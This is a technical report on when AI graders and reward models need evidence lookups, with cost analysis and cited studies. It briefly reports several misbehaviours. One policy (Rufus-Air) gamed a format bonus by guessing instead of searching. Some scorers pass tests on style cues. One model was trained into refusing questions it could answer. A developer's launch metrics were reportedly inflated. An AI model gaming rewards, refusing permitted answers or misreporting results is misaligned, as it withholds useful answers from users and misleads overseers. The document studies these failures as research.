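| Copying | The wording, and any credit given | Famous passages | A corpus match, then the licence or publication date | How much quotation is fair |
| Defamation | The accusation and the name | Famous people's legal history | Court files and other public records | What to do when the records are silent |
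| Breach of privacy | The personal detail | Whether a famous person has made it public | Who is asking, and on what terms | Which terms justify sharing it |
| Advice unsafe for this user | The advice and what the user has disclosed | General risks | The user's circumstances | How much risk the user may accept |
| Skewed patterns across answers | Nothing in one answer; the pattern in a large set | Rough population figures | Counts, and statistics if the target depends on them | The target |

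Searching can't fill in the last column, so the developer should choose a standard before gathering evidence. The stored-knowledge column varies from one scorer to another, so the developer has to measure it.

### Measuring the need

The measurement uses pairs of answers that have the same wording but state different facts:

1. Collect facts that have reliable records. Include famous and obscure subjects, and events from before and after the scorer's training.
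2. Write an answer stating each fact, then copy it and change only the fact. One version might say that Norbert Pellgrave opened Wexcombe Pier in 1991, and the other that he opened it in 1987.
3. Have the scorer choose between the two versions without evidence, then again with evidence and the same instructions.
4. Calculate the accuracy separately for each level of fame and each period.

The false values should be as plausible as the true ones. One way is to use each value equally often as a true value and as a false one, so that 1987 is wrong for Wexcombe Pier but right for another pier. Each statement must also make sense on its own. Vazhentsev and colleagues discarded 21% of their candidate claims with a filter for vague statements, such as "He rose to international fame".

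These invented results show how to interpret the comparison:

| Accuracy without evidence | Accuracy with evidence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 97% | Stored knowledge is enough |
| 55% | 90% | The scorer needs the lookup |
| 55% | 58% | The record doesn't exist, the search misses it, or the scorer misreads it |
| 90% | 82% | Bad search results mislead the scorer |

In the third case, giving the scorer the right page directly would separate a failed search from a failure to read the evidence.

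An overall average can hide the need for evidence. If 80% of the pairs concern famous subjects, a scorer that gets 97% of those right and only 52% of the obscure ones will still average 88%. The number of pairs matters too. With 100 pairs, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the two-point gain from search that Findeis and colleagues measured with their detailed prompt could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.3 points.

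Recent facts need a separate test because benchmarks often avoid them. *AJ-Bench* (2026), which tests judges that use tools, excludes fast-changing content such as shopping and travel from its search tasks, partly because the results would be hard to reproduce. A developer can test such content by saving dated copies of the relevant pages and judging every answer as of that date.

For copying, defamation and privacy, the test can pair the same answer with two different sets of records. The scorer might receive the sentence about Pellgrave's conviction once with a court register that lists the conviction and once with a register that doesn't. Only the scorer that uses evidence needs this test. Invented people work well here because no scorer has stored facts about them and the test accuses nobody real.

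### Why differences in style give a false pass

A scorer can pass by recognising the writer if the correct answers come from one writer and the false ones from another. If the correct answer is the shorter one in 85% of pairs, a scorer that always prefers the shorter answer will be right 85% of the time without knowing any of the facts. The developer may then wrongly decide that search is unnecessary.

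Findeis and colleagues describe a mathematics benchmark in which the correct solutions consistently had fewer steps than the wrong ones. A simple GPT-4o judge scored over 90% on this benchmark but only 75.4% on RewardMATH, whose creators had pointed out the flaw. RewardMATH's questions may also have been harder, so the number of steps may not explain the whole difference.

A developer can check for such clues by blanking out the changed facts in both answers and scoring them again. If the rest of the wording matches, the two answers are now identical and the scorer can do no better than chance. If it still picks the originally correct answer 70% of the time, the pairs differ in some other way that reveals which answer was correct.

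### When a lookup pays

Let L be the loss from one error, e_text the error rate without a lookup, e_lookup the error rate with one, and c the cost of the lookup. The expected loss is L · e_text without the lookup and L · e_lookup + c with it, so a lookup pays when:

L · (e_text − e_lookup) > c

In the example of the 1,000 conviction claims, checking reduced the error rate from 30% to 6.5%, so each check prevented 0.235 errors on average. A one-cent check is worth paying for if an error costs more than 0.01 / 0.235 dollars, or about 4.3 cents. If careful human checking at $7.50 a claim reduced the error rate by the same amount, it would be worth paying for if an error cost more than about $32.

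A developer can also apply the rule to individual claims. The court-record check has a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, so if a claim has probability p of being false, following the check's result is wrong with probability 0.1p + 0.05(1 − p). When p is 2%, following the check is wrong about 5% of the time, compared with 2% for passing the claim unchecked. Following the check produces fewer errors than either passing or rejecting the claim unchecked only when p is between about 5% and 90%.

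A scorer that combined the check with its own estimate would avoid the extra errors, but at 2% it would pass the claim whatever the check returned, so the search would be useless. Findeis and colleagues recommend using a tool only on tasks where the developer is confident it helps.

### When the two kinds of error cost different amounts

The rule assumes that passing a false claim is as harmful as flagging a true one. Suppose instead that passing a false accusation causes a loss of *a* and flagging a true one causes a loss of *b*. Without evidence, the scorer can pass everything, for an average loss of 0.3*a*, or flag everything, for an average loss of 0.7*b*. With the check, the average loss is 0.03*a* + 0.035*b*, plus the resources the check uses.

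| a ÷ b | Best choice without evidence | Loss without evidence | Loss with the check | A one-cent check pays if b exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass everything | 0.30b | 0.065b | 4.3 cents |
| 10 | Flag everything | 0.70b | 0.335b | 2.7 cents |
| 20 | Flag everything | 0.70b | 0.635b | 15.4 cents |
| 25 | Flag everything | 0.70b | 0.785b | Never |

About 4% of the claims that pass the check are still false. If passing a false accusation is more than about 22 times as harmful as losing a true report, the harm from these false claims outweighs the benefit of letting the true reports through. If losing a true report is more than about 7.7 times as harmful as passing a false accusation, passing everything is better than using the check. A more accurate check would be useful over a wider range of these ratios.

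The two kinds of error also spread differently during training. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small models to answer short questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. When a lenient judge accepted a wrong answer, the model mostly learned to repeat it for that question alone, and about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions.

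Wrongly rejecting correct answers did more damage when the rejections concerned one type of question. The training set contained twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and a strict judge rejected eleven of them. After training, one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, declined to answer questions about 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it could name before training. None of those 187 had appeared in the training set. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model correctly named 94% of the capitals it had declined to give, so it had not forgotten most of them.

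In another run, the researchers changed only the twelve verdicts. Llama declined to give 5% of the known capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them all. The twelve mistaken rejections led Llama to withhold about 160 correct answers. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal such losses, and a majority vote of five judges caused the same problem because the judges wrongly rejected the same answers.

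A developer should therefore count false alarms by subject as well as in total. If a court register has gaps for one country, a scorer that treats missing entries as proof of falsehood may teach the policy to stop mentioning convictions in that country. Evidence can also prevent this damage. Judges given the correct answer did not make the models decline questions about any of the capitals. Neither did Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge that worked from memory, so a better judge may be enough for well-known facts.

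### The price and delay of a check

A single training step in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* can involve 512 answers. If each answer contained 20 claims, checking every claim one after another at the speeds Vazhentsev and colleagues measured would take about 2.7 hours with search and under 10 minutes with a probe. Running 100 searches at a time would cut the search time to less than two minutes, but the developer would still pay for the same number of searches. Goodfire estimated that search-based rewards cost about 90 times as much as probes.

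Developers can save time and computation by reusing evidence. For the Binary RAR experiment, Chen and colleagues stored web pages for each prompt in advance, because retrieval and checking can easily become the slowest part of training. They still ran four copies of a 32-billion-parameter checker on a cluster with eight H100 GPUs. In the cross-source study, researchers ran one search per question and had the policy write eight answers from the saved results.

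More elaborate searching does not necessarily improve the verdicts. Pavlíček and colleagues found that methods that decided whether to search again used two to nine times as many model calls as a single search, with no consistent gain in accuracy. The evidence in that test was easy to find, but the extra searching did not make up the loss in full collections either.

### Where the facts can enter

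Outside facts can enter through the labels, the reward during training, tools that the policy uses as it writes, or a check on the finished answer before the user receives it.

Facts used in labels and rewards mostly do not carry over to a model's answers to new questions. Yue and Vance compared their trained models with a simple baseline that samples 32 answers from the untrained model and abstains on the questions where those answers disagree most. On a 100-point scale, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the baseline, and models trained by a judge that saw the correct answers scored 1 point above it. The grader's knowledge corrected about one new answer in a hundred. A reward can only reinforce answers that the policy already produces, and the grader is not available when a user asks something new.

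The researchers also rewarded models for agreeing with the most common answer they had given before training, which required no labels or judge. On average, this came within 0.2 points of training with the answer key. But it would probably not correct mistakes that a model makes consistently. The experiments covered only short questions and small models. Rewards checked against search results have reduced errors much more in long answers, often because the policy left out false claims.

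Labels and rewards suit habits that apply to many answers, such as avoiding insults, declining when unsure and not inventing details. Labels are enough for most insults. For invented details, a reward computed during training has an advantage over labels because it can respond to the policy's latest mistakes. Correcting a skewed pattern requires rewards during training.

A developer can also gather the facts for each question once and give them to the judge. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) does this when training agents that write research reports. Its judge scores one criterion at a time from 0 to 4 and receives supporting evidence with each factual criterion. The judge doesn't have to search, but it could miss an invented conviction that none of the criteria cover.

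Search tools help the policy with facts that change or that it never learned, such as the name of Wexcombe's new mayor. The grader may not need to search too. In the web-search tasks in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the policy can search and open pages, while the grader checks answers against a stored correct one. An exact match scores 1, a non-matching answer that is far too long scores 0, and a judge compares the rest with the stored answer.

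The policy may still answer from memory. *Rufus-Air* (2026) had to remove a bonus for correctly formatted answers after its policy learned to earn it by guessing instead of searching. That policy now needs at least two successful tool calls to earn a positive reward, but it could still make the calls and ignore the results.

A policy may also fail to find or open the right page. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a wrong hint raised the share of answers naming the suggested candidate from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. In the ten cases where Qwen3.5 adopted the hint, its searches found the page with the right evidence eight times, but it opened the page only three times. In the 21 cases where Nemotron adopted the hint, its searches never found the page.

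Checking an output before release suits the detection of harms that depend on current records or on the recipient. The check can compare an accusation with recent court decisions, block a falsehood that someone has already reported, and take account of who is asking for an address. When advice depends on the user's health or finances, the policy can often get the missing facts by asking the user.

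A release check may be a simpler way to catch copying than a learned reward. OLMoTrace takes about 4.5 seconds per answer and does not depend on what a reward model has memorised. The developer can add a book or record a new licence without retraining. The policy also keeps its ability to quote on request, which ParaPO nearly eliminated in one model. Detecting copied plots would still require a judge.

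The developer pays for a release check every time the policy answers. At one cent each, checking a million training answers costs $10,000, while checking 100 million answers to users costs $1 million. If one in a thousand of those answers to users accuses a named person of something, checking just the accusations would cost $1,000, and a text-only classifier can usually select them.

### What developers disclose

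OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes graders with web access, including one that looked for factual errors in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. People who checked the claims it had extracted agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. This comparison did not test whether the grader had overlooked any claims.

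For two public sets of questions, OpenAI's o3 model listed the claims in each answer, then checked them in batches of ten with a browsing tool and marked each one true, false or unsure. The system card describes both graders as evaluations of the finished models and does not say whether either supplied a training reward. It does say that OpenAI used a score for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) as a reward.

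OpenAI's later system cards give less detail about factual grading. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports how often the model made errors in conversations that users had flagged, but doesn't say whether the grader could search. It also warns that a separate judge for fabricated facts has lower precision, meaning more of its flags are false alarms. The GPT-6 Astra card (September 2026) uses the same two measures of error in flagged conversations and also doesn't describe the grader's tools.

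OpenAI also published a hallucination rate for Astra on an internal test. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the rate fell from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and returned to 4.2% by the next day. OpenAI attributed the changes in its launch figures to fixes and said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, said the system card gave "barely any details" about the test, not even the number of questions.
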